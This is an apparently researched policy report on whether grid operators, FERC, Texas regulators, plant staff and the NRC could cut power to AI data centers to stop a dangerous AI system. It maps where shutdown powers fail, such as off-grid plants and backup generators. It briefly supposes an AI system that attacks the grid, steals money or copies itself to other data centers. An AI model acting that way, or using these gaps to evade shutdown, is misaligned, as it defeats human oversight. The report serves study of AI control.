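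But few, if any, of the 29 turbines are at Abilene. GE Vernova (2025), which makes them, announced that Crusoe, the campus's developer, had ordered them for its AI data centers. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe didn't say where it would put them. Cleanview thought most or all of them might go to Abilene, but the 360 MW plant that Crusoe had finished there by January 2026 had only five GE Vernova turbines, plus some from another maker. Others may be meant for the campus next door, which Crusoe (2026) is developing for Microsoft with its own power plant.

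The campus is also connected to the grid, which Crusoe says is its main source of power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a data center directory based on satellite images and company statements, lists a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW one that looked complete in July 2026. By September, Oracle said it had delivered buildings with 618 MW of computing equipment. The small substation and the gas plant could supply only 560 MW together, so the large substation was probably in use by then.

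Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings, with 824 MW of computing equipment, were running by November 1. The 360 MW gas plant could power at most 44% of that equipment, and less if it also had to power the cooling. If Texas's grid operator had the campus disconnected from the grid, the campus would lose most of its main power supply. It might lose all of it for a while if the turbines were overloaded or weren't already running. Turbines of this type take 5 to 8 minutes to reach full power.

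Opening the public grid's breaker at Abilene could stop more than half of the computing there, unless the site has enough backup besides the plant that Crusoe has built. The breaker would have been almost useless for stopping the computing if the plant had the 29 turbines that were reported.

### How reliable off-grid sites have been

A plant that can run without the grid for an hour may not run reliably without it for a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects plan for 99% or 99.9% availability without the grid, which allows 88 or 9 hours of outage a year, respectively. A grid connection would cut that to about a tenth. They estimate that the US grid averages about 99.93% availability, or 6 hours of outage a year. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this industry and is optimistic about it, so they are unlikely to understate how reliable these plants are.

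Results in 2026 have been mixed. The gas turbines at the off-grid site in Virginia went down together in an outage that July. Axios reported that Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, but Abilene has a grid connection, so it is weak evidence about off-grid sites. A small data center in Sparks, Nevada, runs on solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Its developer, Crusoe, says it reached 99.2% availability over seven months.

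The computers cause some of the trouble, because hundreds of thousands of chips start and stop together during training, making power demand swing. Almost all of the more than three dozen power experts interviewed for *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) said the strain on equipment was evident. Several described broken cranks on small gas engines. One said turbines at Colossus had cracked before xAI added batteries. Batteries wear out too, and some sites have had to replace them within months or even weeks.

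Malik also quotes a person involved in financing data centers who said that some were running closer to 80% of the time, which would mean more than ten weeks of downtime a year. The figure comes from one unnamed source and isn't limited to off-grid sites, so it may not be typical. But the swings are probably harder for an islanded plant to handle.

Developers can improve reliability if they have time. Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability for a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas, and the extra engineering delayed first power from 2027 to 2028. By contrast, Microsoft chose its Fairwater site in Atlanta for the quality of the utility supply, and left out on-site generation and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips. If the utility opened the breakers at Fairwater, the chips would stop immediately.

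### What opening the connection would do

The table assumes that someone opens every line between the site and the grid that can carry the data center's supply. Disconnecting even an ordinary data center affects the rest of the grid. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that grid frequency spiked when Virginia's data centers moved to backup power in July 2026. Disconnecting one site would have a much smaller effect.

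| Arrangement | Does this stop the data center's main supply? | What else loses power? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid supply | Yes, at once | Nothing, if the lines serve only the data center |
| Grid supply from a nuclear plant next door (Susquehanna's new arrangement) | Yes, if all the circuits open and no private feeder remains | Nothing; the reactors keep supplying the grid |
| Behind the meter at a US nuclear plant | Almost certainly, because the reactor shuts down | The region loses the reactor's exports, 780 MW in the example, and may have to cut off customers if reserves are short |
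| Behind the meter, with a gas plant big enough for the whole load and designed to island | No | The region loses any power the plant was exporting |
| Grid supply plus a smaller gas plant (Abilene) | Mostly, and perhaps completely if the gas plant is overloaded | Usually nothing |
| Off-grid gas plant (the Socrates project in Ohio) | No, because there is no connection to open | Nothing |

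## Who may order a disconnection under federal rules

Disconnecting a US nuclear plant from the grid would almost certainly cut off the main power supply to a data center behind the meter. A transmission owner's staff could do this in minutes, but they would want to know that whoever gave the order had the right to give it. For sites connected to the interstate grid, that right depends first on the Federal Power Act, which divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states.

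### What FERC regulates and what the states regulate

FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer intends to resell the power. States regulate retail sales, local distribution lines, and most decisions about building power plants. The law treats nearly all transmission on the eastern grid as interstate, even if the power travels only a mile, because the grid crosses so many state borders.

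A data center's power supply can fall under both federal and state regulation. If a Pennsylvania utility buys power from a generator, moves it over high-voltage lines and sells it to a data center, FERC regulates the utility's purchase and the transmission, and the state commission regulates the sale to the data center. If the data center instead buys directly from a reactor next door over a private line, there is no wholesale purchase for FERC to regulate, but FERC still regulates the reactor's connection to the grid.

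According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, FERC found that it has exclusive jurisdiction over connecting power plants to the interstate transmission system, although several companies had argued that much of co-location was a matter for the states. FERC did not decide who has authority over connecting the data center. Federal rules therefore reach a co-located data center mainly through the plant's connection and any grid service that somebody buys for the data center.

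FERC judges a grid operator's rules by whether they are "just and reasonable" and treat similar customers alike. An operator can propose new rules under section 205 of the Act, and FERC can replace existing ones under section 206. These tests mostly concern prices and fair access. If PJM proposed a rule that let it cut off one company's data center because of the software running there, other parties would probably call the rule discriminatory, and PJM would struggle to defend it on reliability grounds.

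### The case FERC opened in February 2025

On February 20, 2025, less than four months after rejecting the Susquehanna amendment, FERC took up the general rules the amendment had lacked. It ordered PJM and the region's transmission owners to "show cause," meaning they had to defend PJM's tariff (its rulebook for grid service) or explain how they would fix it. FERC combined the case with a complaint Constellation had filed against PJM.

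PJM withdrew its 2024 guidance on co-located load while it waited for FERC to decide. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* recounts that PJM defended its tariff in March but accepted that some clarifications might help. PJM described eight ways to serve a co-located load, three of which already existed, and supported five of the eight.

On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable. Developers couldn't tell which steps they had to take, and transmission owners had treated them differently, according to the Troutman Energy Report. FERC also objected that PJM had no service designed for data centers that were willing and able to limit their use of the grid. If such a site had to take full network service, other companies might build expensive lines for power it would never draw.

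The same order addressed an older rule for sites with their own generators. The rule let the company supplying such a site lower its transmission charges by subtracting the generator's output from the site's peak demand. FERC found that this shifted costs onto other customers and told PJM to revise the rule. In June 2026 it opened its new services to these sites as well, provided they could limit what they drew from the grid.

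### The four services

An "eligible customer," which may be a utility or a power marketer, often takes transmission service on a data center's behalf. PJM's contract for the service is then with that customer rather than with the data center.

Network service covers the data center's gross demand, meaning all the power it consumes, even if the plant next door normally supplies most of that power. PJM plans the grid and buys generating capacity for the whole amount.

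Interim non-firm service is for customers who want network service but have to wait for grid upgrades. PJM works out how much power it can reliably deliver in the meantime and may interrupt the service. When the upgrades are complete, the customer moves to network service automatically.

Firm contract demand service reserves a fixed amount of grid power. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that PJM plans and buys capacity only for that amount. PJM has no obligation to supply more, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*.

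Non-firm contract demand service lets the customer buy transmission as needed, but PJM doesn't have to supply any when the grid has no spare capacity.

Suppose a data center uses 500 MW, with 400 MW coming from the plant next door and 100 MW from the grid. The customer reserves 100 MW under either contract demand service. Network service doesn't allow partial reservations, so it would cover all 500 MW. For interim service, the table is based on the assumption that PJM can deliver 100 MW until the upgrades are complete.

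| Service | When PJM may interrupt grid power | What the site keeps if PJM interrupts | What the grid supplies if the plant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | When it sheds firm load in an emergency | 400 MW from the plant | Up to 500 MW |
| Interim non-firm | Early in a shortage, or when the lines can't carry enough | 400 MW from the plant | Up to 100 MW, if PJM can spare it |
| Firm contract demand | When it sheds firm load in an emergency | 400 MW from the plant | 100 MW |
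| Non-firm contract demand | Early in a shortage, or when the lines can't carry enough | 400 MW from the plant | Up to 100 MW, if PJM can spare it |

"Early in a shortage" means before PJM calls on customers in its pre-emergency program, who have agreed to use less power when supplies run low. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, approved this order of priority. PJM had told FERC that its systems couldn't yet distinguish among the services, because every customer in the region was on network service. PJM would need new systems to curtail part of a site's supply and leave the rest.

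Under all four services, interrupting grid power cuts at most a fifth of this site's electricity. To stop the whole supply, PJM would also have to order the plant to shut down. That order alone would do little under network service, because the site could draw all 500 MW from the grid. Under firm contract demand, the site would have to cut its consumption to 100 MW or start its backup generators.

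A customer can also take a contract demand service and reserve little or nothing, which leaves PJM with little or nothing to interrupt. The transmission owners wanted to charge such customers extra because the customers would still benefit from the connection. FERC declined to create the charge without better evidence of the costs. The transmission owners also said they knew of no existing or proposed co-located customer that had chosen to run islanded.

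### Whether the rules reach power from the plant

None of the four services appears to give PJM the right to stop the flow of power from the plant to the data center. The limits in the June order apply to "withdrawals," meaning power the site takes from the transmission system.

The order requires equipment that enforces those limits. PJM had proposed this requirement for customers on non-firm services, and FERC extended it to firm contract demand. A customer that relies on an automatic protection scheme must have a separate backup that can do the whole job when the first scheme fails or needs maintenance. FERC's caution seems sensible after the failure at Susquehanna in 2023.

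PJM and the transmission owner may review the design, and their engineers decide how many devices a site needs and where they go. The transmission owners asked FERC for a rule stating that PJM could require equipment on both sides of the point of interconnection, but FERC refused. Developers described a simple version of the equipment that monitors power flow, adjusts the site's consumption or generation, and disconnects the site from the grid if necessary. That would leave the line between the power plant and the data center connected, so the computing could continue.

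An isolation breaker like the one at Susquehanna can cut off the data center itself, but FERC's order doesn't let PJM open one on demand. FERC told PJM to file any metering and data requirements it needs to monitor each site's use of the grid, limit withdrawals and check relay settings. A communication link built for those purposes might also carry a command to disconnect the data center from the plant, but PJM would need separate authority to send that command.

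In its proposal, PJM reserved the right to curtail the new services where continuing them "would endanger persons or property." A lawyer could argue that a dangerous AI system meets that description. However, PJM listed this power alongside routine ones, such as interrupting service to repair a line, and said it would use them without discriminating among customers. FERC didn't discuss the phrase in its ruling on curtailment. Even if the phrase did cover a dangerous AI system, it applies only to grid service, so in the example PJM could interrupt the 100 MW but not the 400 MW.

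Network service is the hardest case because all 500 MW counts as load on the grid. In a shortage, PJM might want the data center to cut more than the 100 MW it was drawing from the grid, since the plant could send the freed power to other customers. It is unclear whether PJM could order this. Even if it could, it would need the site's cooperation, because no public breaker isolates the data center.

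### What happens to a customer that disobeys

PJM wanted to bar a customer from the new services after one failure to follow an order to curtail or shed load. FERC thought this too strict and decided instead that a second failure would end the service agreement for that site. If the control equipment malfunctions, the first incident can suspend service for up to 120 days, and the second ends the agreement.

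PJM argued that fines alone wouldn't be enough, because many of these customers could choose to pay them and keep drawing power. The formula FERC adopted suggests that PJM was right. The basic penalty multiplies the excess megawatts by an hourly rate and by the number of five-minute intervals in which the site exceeded its limit. The rate is twice the price of firm contract demand service. If that service cost $87,600 per megawatt per year, or $10 an hour, a site that drew 50 MW too much for a full hour would pay:

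50 MW × $20 × 12 intervals = $12,000

Repeated violations add daily, weekly, monthly and finally annual charges. At the same assumed price, the annual charge on 50 MW would be about $8.8 million, which a company with a contract like SpaceX's with Anthropic could easily decide to pay.

Ending the service agreement is a much stronger threat. FERC's December 2025 order requires someone to take transmission service for a data center at a synchronized plant. If PJM ended the agreement, the customer could switch to network service, but only after the necessary grid upgrades were complete. Until then, the plant would presumably have to run islanded or stop supplying the data center, unless another company could take service for the site.

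A nuclear plant almost certainly couldn't run while disconnected from the grid, so this penalty might indirectly let PJM end the plant's supply to the data center. A gas plant, however, might respond by disconnecting from the grid and supplying only the data center. PJM could use the penalty only after repeated violations of the grid rules, which makes it far too slow for an emergency.

### Whether a utility may disconnect a site by hand

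The developers also argued that PJM didn't need to expel customers, because transmission owners can manually disconnect a site that seriously threatens the grid. PJM didn't deny that they could, but said that cutting off a large load suddenly and without coordination can have "disastrous and dangerous cascading system effects." FERC agreed with PJM that the customer should be responsible for staying within its limits, and that transmission owners shouldn't have to enforce those limits manually.

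PJM's warning also applies to AI emergencies. A transmission owner planning to disconnect a very large site should tell PJM first, if there is time, so that other plants can reduce their output.

Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, which supplies local cooperatives in the region, asked FERC to consider protecting utilities from damages claims if they had to disconnect a co-located load. FERC found that no one had shown that this protection was needed. A utility that disconnected an AI data center might have other legal defenses, but FERC's order gives it no special protection. Because losses could reach tens of millions of dollars a day, the utility's lawyers would probably want a clear instruction from PJM or the government before a disconnection.

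### FERC's orders to the regional grid operators

On the same day as the June order on co-location, FERC told all six regional grid operators it regulates to defend or change their rules for large loads. (Texas's operator, ERCOT, is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.) The US Energy Department had prompted this the previous October, when it asked FERC to speed up large connections and asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over them.

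White & Case, a law firm, reports that the operators had 30 days to say whether their regions had enough generation for existing and new large loads, and 60 days to justify their tariffs or propose changes. FERC (2026) suggested that a large load could mean a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. This definition would include nearly any data center that could train a leading AI model.

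Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC didn't impose national rules and stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to find them. He described this "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

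If FERC takes charge of how large loads connect to the grid, it might be able to set conditions for connecting, such as the disclosures that the EA Forum post proposed. But FERC would have to tie those conditions to its own duties, and its reasons for acting in June were grid reliability and fair access.

FERC has also declined to find that PJM may refuse transmission service to large loads it can't reliably serve. In March 2026, it rejected a complaint from the market monitor seeking that finding because the monitor hadn't shown that PJM would break any legal requirement without that authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

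### PJM's plan to curtail new large loads

PJM's more immediate problem was that it expected to run short of generation. Its July 2026 auction for future capacity secured 6,831 MW less than it needed for reliability, a gap nearly three times the output of the Susquehanna plant. In a filing that month, PJM (2026) told FERC that it was working on a "framework for service during periods of insufficient resource adequacy," or rules for who gets power when there isn't enough.

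PJM filed the plan on August 13. Gayed (2026) describes it in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter. From June 2027, new data centers of 50 MW or more whose developers hadn't arranged new generating capacity would have been among the first customers PJM curtailed in a shortage. Starting with the auction for 2029/30, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for them.

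The plan would probably have made new gas plants more attractive than deals with existing reactors. A data center that came with a new gas plant could have avoided being curtailed first, but one that bought power from an existing reactor might not have qualified, because it would have added demand without adding supply.

PJM acknowledged that it lacked the authority to carry out these curtailments without the cooperation of state governments, according to a Reuters paraphrase quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. Because this is a paraphrase, the exact legal claim is uncertain.

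PJM can order load shedding, but its orders specify how much load to cut in a zone. It seems to lack authority to choose particular retail customers in advance to be cut first. Under the plan, PJM would instead have notified the utilities, which would have reduced the data centers' grid demand or moved it to backup generators. The plan therefore wouldn't have stopped most of the computing even if FERC had approved it.

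On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to data centers. In the order Gayed quotes, FERC found that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." PJM couldn't write such terms into a federal tariff. Another objection was the possible discrimination that Howland reported. The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

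In June, FERC had let PJM curtail some co-located loads before other customers. The October decision probably differs because the June rules apply when a company takes a transmission service knowing that PJM may interrupt it, while the August plan would have imposed early curtailment on retail customers for being new and large. A data center whose supplier buys firm service is therefore fairly safe from being singled out under federal rules. A site can move from non-firm to firm contract demand, but FERC barred it from moving the same load back for five years.

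FERC did accept PJM's 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads, both of which could help officials who wanted to disconnect a data center in an AI emergency. Reuters reported that the registry would track the sites' locations and power consumption. Sites that have never connected to PJM's grid probably won't appear in the registry.

PJM may submit a revised plan. It could also ask the states to require curtailment terms in their utilities' contracts with data centers, but 13 states and Washington, D.C., would all have to act to cover the whole region.

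### The November 2026 filings

Five regional operators filed their proposed reforms in mid-November, about three months after the original 60-day deadline. Patel (2026) called the proposals sweeping in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. According to Howland, PJM proposed a joint one-year review, and other operators' proposals included flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

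Rules that reward flexible demand could increase the number of data centers whose grid supply an operator may interrupt. They would give developers another reason to install generators, because a data center that can keep computing without the grid can offer more flexibility.

FERC still has to decide which proposals to accept. Its June orders gave other parties 30 days to comment on the operators' responses. If that schedule still applies, comments are due in mid-December, and a decision before then is unlikely.

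## Disconnection in Texas and state laws for off-grid supply

FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan partly because it would have determined which retail customers lost power, which is a matter for the states. Texas doesn't have this problem because its main grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, so one state agency, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, oversees both the utilities and the grid operator, ERCOT. In June 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 6, which requires utilities to be able to cut off new large customers when the grid runs short of power. Some other states have instead made it easier to supply a data center with no grid connection.

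### The "kill switch"

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of Texas households lost power and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept their power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Legislators didn't want households to lose power again while data centers kept theirs. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill's sponsors cite an ERCOT estimate that demand would grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, on a grid that peaked at 86 GW in 2024. They wanted to manage that growth to prevent reliability risks.

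The provision of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* nicknamed the "kill switch" requires every utility serving a customer at transmission voltage to have a protocol for curtailing that customer during firm load shed, the Texas term for last-resort load shedding. The protocol must include installing any necessary equipment before the customer connects. It covers only loads that connect after December 31, 2025.

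The provision makes utilities responsible for the disconnection protocol, while ERCOT ensures that they have one. It doesn't mention remote control, although Inside Climate News described it as a power for ERCOT to disconnect data centers remotely, and the law firm Bracewell (2025) also read it as direct control by ERCOT. The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as feasible, so that they shed load in a coordinated way. ERCOT would probably order a cut and a utility's control room would open the breaker, much as in any rotating outage. The main change is that the utility has to prepare in advance to cut off this particular customer.

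The curtailment provision has no minimum size. The 75 MW threshold that press accounts usually give comes from another part of the law, on standards for connecting large loads, and the commission may lower it. In 2025 some analysts worried that developers would build just below 75 MW, and the commission's staff suggested seeking comments from projects above 25 MW, Inside Climate News reported. The commission's chairman preferred to keep 75 MW until the rules were final. The choice of threshold makes little difference for the largest training campuses, but a smaller site could still run copies of a finished model.

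The notice requirement has caused similar confusion. Data center developers lobbied for 24 hours' warning before ERCOT could turn off their grid power. In the enacted text, the 24 hours apply to a voluntary service, in which ERCOT pays large users to reduce demand ahead of an expected emergency. The provision on firm load shed, which is mandatory, sets no minimum notice. Utility Dive distinguished the two when it reported the signing, and quoted Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG, who thought advance warning was essential for the voluntary program because data centers contain billions of dollars' worth of sensitive equipment. The lack of a minimum for mandatory cuts matters because a day's warning would ruin any attempt to surprise a hostile AI system.

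The law exempts critical natural gas facilities and "critical load industrial customers," which are sites where a power interruption would create dangerous or life-threatening conditions on the premises. A chemical plant might qualify, but a data center running software for hospitals probably wouldn't, because the danger would be at the hospitals. The industry has raised this concern.

Another provision requires large loads to tell their utility about on-site backup generation that could supply at least half of their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has deployed nearly all the services available in its market, it may have the utility order these customers to start their generators or reduce their load. A data center with enough generators could therefore comply without reducing its computing.

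The statute defines this backup generation as generation that can't export to ERCOT's grid, regardless of how often it runs. A gas plant that supplies a data center every day would seem to qualify if it can't export. ERCOT's order would then effectively require the data center to keep using the private plant.

### New data centers at existing plants

Texas has much stronger powers over a data center that sets up beside an existing power plant, as Amazon's did at Susquehanna. If the plant was registered with ERCOT as a stand-alone generator on September 1, 2025, its owner must notify ERCOT before supplying a new large load behind the meter, which is known in Texas as a net-metering arrangement. Once ERCOT has the information it needs, it has 120 days to study the effects on the grid. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or impose conditions. If the commission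 misses the deadline, the arrangement is considered approved.

The local utility may object for reasonable cause, but Bracewell points out that environmental and community groups have no standing in these cases. An AI safety organization presumably wouldn't have standing either.

Legislators worried that private deals would take away power that other Texans relied on. If a plant offered ERCOT dispatchable capacity (power available on demand) before a deal, the commission must therefore require it to make at least as much available afterward whenever ERCOT expects an emergency. The commission may also require the data center to reduce its load "during certain events," and it must review open-ended conditions at least every five years.

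By the end of May 2026 the commission had approved two arrangements, according to ERCOT's *Current Status of Net-Metering Arrangements Involving Existing Generators* (2026). One pairs a 760 MW data center with a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the data center must reduce its use or switch to backup generation, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. When both are running at full power, the plant normally exports about:

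1,099 MW − 760 MW = 339 MW

After the instruction, all 1,099 MW should be available to other customers. ERCOT can therefore make this data center stop using the plant next door while the plant keeps running, which PJM cannot do. At Susquehanna, under the original behind-the-meter arrangement, a grid operator would have had to give up a reactor's output to stop the data center from using it.

### The dispute over a second data center

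The other approval was for a 265 MW data center beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* that commissioners voted for it 5–0. Crusoe, which also developed the Abilene campus, then wanted to put a 260 MW data center behind the same wind farm.

ERCOT recommended that this data center also be able to curtail fully within 30 minutes. That would bring the combined curtailment obligation to 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm can produce. Crusoe and its partners called this improper double-counting, according to White & Case.

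Their objection has some force. Suppose the wind farm is at full output, both data centers are at full load, and the grid supplies the difference:

265 MW + 260 MW − 265.5 MW = 259.5 MW from the grid

Turning off the original data center would end those imports and leave 5.5 MW to export. The grid would be 265 MW better off, which is almost exactly what the wind farm can produce. But the new data center would still consume nearly all the wind power. The commission sided with ERCOT on July 23, concluding that leaving one data center on would undermine the goal of making the generation available to the grid, Construction Dive reported.

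The July order also requires the data center to be able to shed its whole load within 30 minutes, by opening a breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable," and the site may volunteer for a 10-minute response. The data center can't take part in paid demand-response programs tied to the arrangement, because the commission regards the ability to shut down quickly as a condition of using the plant.

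A wind farm can't raise its output on demand, so the statute's mandatory condition on dispatchable capacity probably didn't apply here. The commission seems to have used its optional power to make the customer reduce load. A later commission might be more lenient with another wind or solar project, although it would have to explain why it was departing from precedent.

Amazon and the power company Vistra have applied to build a data center campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, southwest of Fort Worth, and their application was still pending in late July. If the commission imposed the same terms, ERCOT could make the data center give up the plant's power without shutting down a reactor. This would be close to the selective switch that Susquehanna lacked, although Amazon could still run its backup generators.

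### Which sites can keep using their own plants

These conditions apply to a fairly narrow group of sites. The review doesn't apply if the plant's registration already included a co-located large load when the plant started up, or if the data center's parent company held a majority interest in the plant on January 1, 2025. Bracewell notes that the review also excludes plants built in the future. Most of the gas plants that developers are planning for AI are new, so Texas has little or no power over the private supply they would provide. Its power is strongest when developers reuse old plants.

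A data center with a new plant may still be subject to the firm load shed provision if a utility serves it at transmission voltage. It is unclear whether the "load" to be curtailed means everything the data center consumes or only what it draws from the grid. If the plant can't export, ERCOT would have no reason to stop the data center from using it, since nobody else could use the power. If it can, ERCOT might well want the output, but the provision doesn't clearly require the owner to hand it over. The provision is probably best read as letting Texas cut off the grid supply to such a site, but not make it stop using its own plant.

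Off-grid sites are almost certainly outside all of these powers. The interconnection standards apply to customers asking for a grid connection, the firm load shed provision applies to utilities' customers, and the co-location review applies to plants registered with ERCOT. In June 2026, ERCOT told Utility Dive that truly islanded facilities "would generally fall outside" its interconnection process, though they might have to register with the commission. Officials could learn from registration that a plant exists, but they wouldn't gain a way to switch it off.

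An owner might try to avoid the co-location review by disconnecting an existing plant from the grid entirely. The law requires ERCOT to study the "removal of generation" along with the net-metering arrangement, which suggests that legislators were thinking about the loss of capacity. But if neither the plant nor the data center is still connected to the grid, the owner could argue that there is no net-metering arrangement to review.

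Even where ERCOT has the most authority to disconnect data centers, developers have good reason to make sure their computers can keep running. Chris Talley, cofounder of GridTracker, wrote after the July order that co-location in Texas "now essentially requires full backup capacity," meaning equipment that could carry the load off-grid for a meaningful time, not just through a brief interruption. He called this an untested assumption.

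The campus beside the wind farm may be an early example. Developers also plan off-grid gas turbines there. Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe-Google campus became Texas' co-location test case* reports that the turbines are expected to emit 4.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Google confirmed an agreement to buy the wind power but said it had no contract in place for the turbines. If the servers could switch to the turbines, ERCOT could get the wind farm's output back without interrupting the computing. That would help the grid in a winter storm, but it would also mean that the order couldn't be used to stop an AI system running there.

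### When Texas could use the switch

Utilities may use the "kill switch" provision only during firm load shed, so a misaligned AI system on a healthy grid wouldn't trigger it. The commission has slightly more room when it sets conditions for co-location, because the statute doesn't define the "certain events" in which a data center may have to reduce its load. However, the conditions must be necessary to maintain system reliability. A condition covering an AI system that attacks the grid might meet that test, but one covering a system that steals money or copies itself to other data centers probably wouldn't.

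Texas has nevertheless enacted something close to the off switch that Ulrik Horn suggested, justified by the needs of the grid. The bill attracted more attention than Horn expected, including a memorable nickname and industry lobbying over its terms, but the legislature passed it. To cover AI emergencies, legislators could later extend the purposes for which utilities may use the equipment already in place, though they would still have to deal with backup generators and off-grid sites.

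It is unclear whether any utility has used the new authority to disconnect a data center. There have been few chances to use it, because the firm load shed provision covers only loads connected since the start of 2026, and the commission approved the first co-location arrangements in April and May of that year. A site's arrangement can also be approved long before the site has any working computers.

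The number of sites with a switch should grow, perhaps slowly. In June 2026 the commission approved rules for ERCOT to study projects of 75 MW or more in batches. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT was tracking over 438 GW of requests from large loads, nearly 90% of them from data centers, and expected to publish the transmission plan for the first batch in fall 2027. Many of those projects will never be built, because developers often file similar requests in several places.

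The batch rules also let a customer connect on the condition that ERCOT may curtail its power when local lines are overloaded. ERCOT could then interrupt some data centers even when the state as a whole has plenty of electricity.

In September the commission adopted its standards for connecting large loads. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee from its earlier proposal and gave developers more time to reach the milestones for switching on. These changes affect the cost and timing of a connection but leave the statute's curtailment duties in place. The lower cost and extra time may persuade a few developers to join the grid, where those duties apply.

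Other states could copy parts of Texas's approach. Kavulla suggested that states in PJM's region could require data centers to participate in demand response as a condition of connecting, or offer faster connections to those that agreed to participate. FERC's objection to PJM's plan would not apply to these state measures.

### States that exempt off-grid suppliers

New Hampshire, Utah and West Virginia passed laws in 2025 that make private power easier to build. The laws differ in who qualifies and in how strictly they separate a private supplier from the grid.

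New Hampshire's House Bill 672 exempts electricity providers from regulation as public utilities as long as they stay disconnected from the public grid. A developer could use the law to build a plant and sell its output to a data center, though the law is not specifically about data centers.

Utah's Senate Bill 132 applies to users whose new demand is expected to reach 100 MW within five years. It gives them alternatives to ordinary utility service, including a closed private system isolated from the utility's network. A leading AI campus would easily be big enough to qualify, but a 60 MW data center would not.

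West Virginia's House Bill 2014 promotes microgrids, which are local networks with their own generation, in certified districts that can host large data centers. It is less strict about isolation than the Utah and New Hampshire laws, since a plant in such a district may sell surplus power on the wholesale market, which requires a grid connection. FERC would regulate those sales, and the grid operator would have some authority over the plant through its connection. An isolated plant in Utah or New Hampshire would be subject to neither form of oversight.

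The three laws mainly concern who may sell electricity and which rules apply to the seller, and none is known to include an emergency disconnection power like the one in Texas. If a supplier is exempt from utility regulation and has no grid connection, neither the state utility commission nor a grid operator is likely to have authority to order a shutdown for electrical reasons.

Exempting sites only while they stay isolated could also keep some of them off the grid for longer. Developers who had planned to connect later may decide not to if their private plants work well and connecting would end the exemption.

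Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a similar federal bill, the DATA Act, in January 2026. It would exempt new electricity suppliers from federal utility regulation if they stayed fully separate from the bulk power system. The exemption might change little at first, because FERC already has little to regulate at an off-grid site. It would matter more if it also covered the Energy Department's emergency powers under section 202(c), which are among the few federal electricity powers that an official could try to use against an off-grid plant.

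## Who else could stop the power

Grid operators and utility commissions may have no control over a data center in Utah or New Hampshire with its own isolated plant. But the plant still has operators and a fuel supplier, it usually needs an air permit, and a court can give orders to its owner. Nearly all the public powers described here apply to the power plant, so they would not stop the data center's backup generators.

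### The people at the site

Plant operators could act fastest. A reactor operator can manually trigger a scram, which shuts down the reactor by driving the control rods into the core within seconds. Gas turbine operators can cut off the fuel about as quickly. Plant staff could also disconnect only the data center by opening its feeder breaker, and a grid-connected plant might then keep supplying everyone else.

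Reactor operators hold federal licenses and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), must run the plant safely and be capable of "timely action in response to plant conditions." US operators shut down reactors quickly by hand several times a year, usually because equipment has failed. An operator would probably want the company's approval before stopping the reactor because of a dangerous program in the data center next door, since that isn't a plant condition.

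The company has more freedom. Its license allows it to run the reactor but doesn't require it to, so the main legal obstacle to cutting the power is probably its contract with the data center. Power contracts often excuse a supplier from delivering during events outside its control, but it is unclear whether an AI emergency would count. The two companies could settle this in advance with a clause that lets plant staff open the feeder breaker after an agreed warning.

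The data center's owner needs no special authority to switch off its own equipment. Its staff can open the main breaker and keep the backup generators from starting, which outsiders can't easily do. Where the owner rents out the computers, the renter can act too. For example, SpaceX could cut the power to the computers Anthropic rents near Memphis, and Anthropic could halt its own programs with the power still on. Owners often switch off equipment for maintenance, but there seems to be no public case of one cutting a building's power because of what an AI system was doing.

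### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC can suspend or revoke a reactor's license. *§ 2.202 Orders* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, allows this for a violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other facts the NRC considers sufficient. The owner normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. But the NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that "the public health, safety, or interest so requires," or that a violation was willful. The owner can object that the NRC acted on mere suspicion, but the official hearing the objection may not suspend the order in the meantime.

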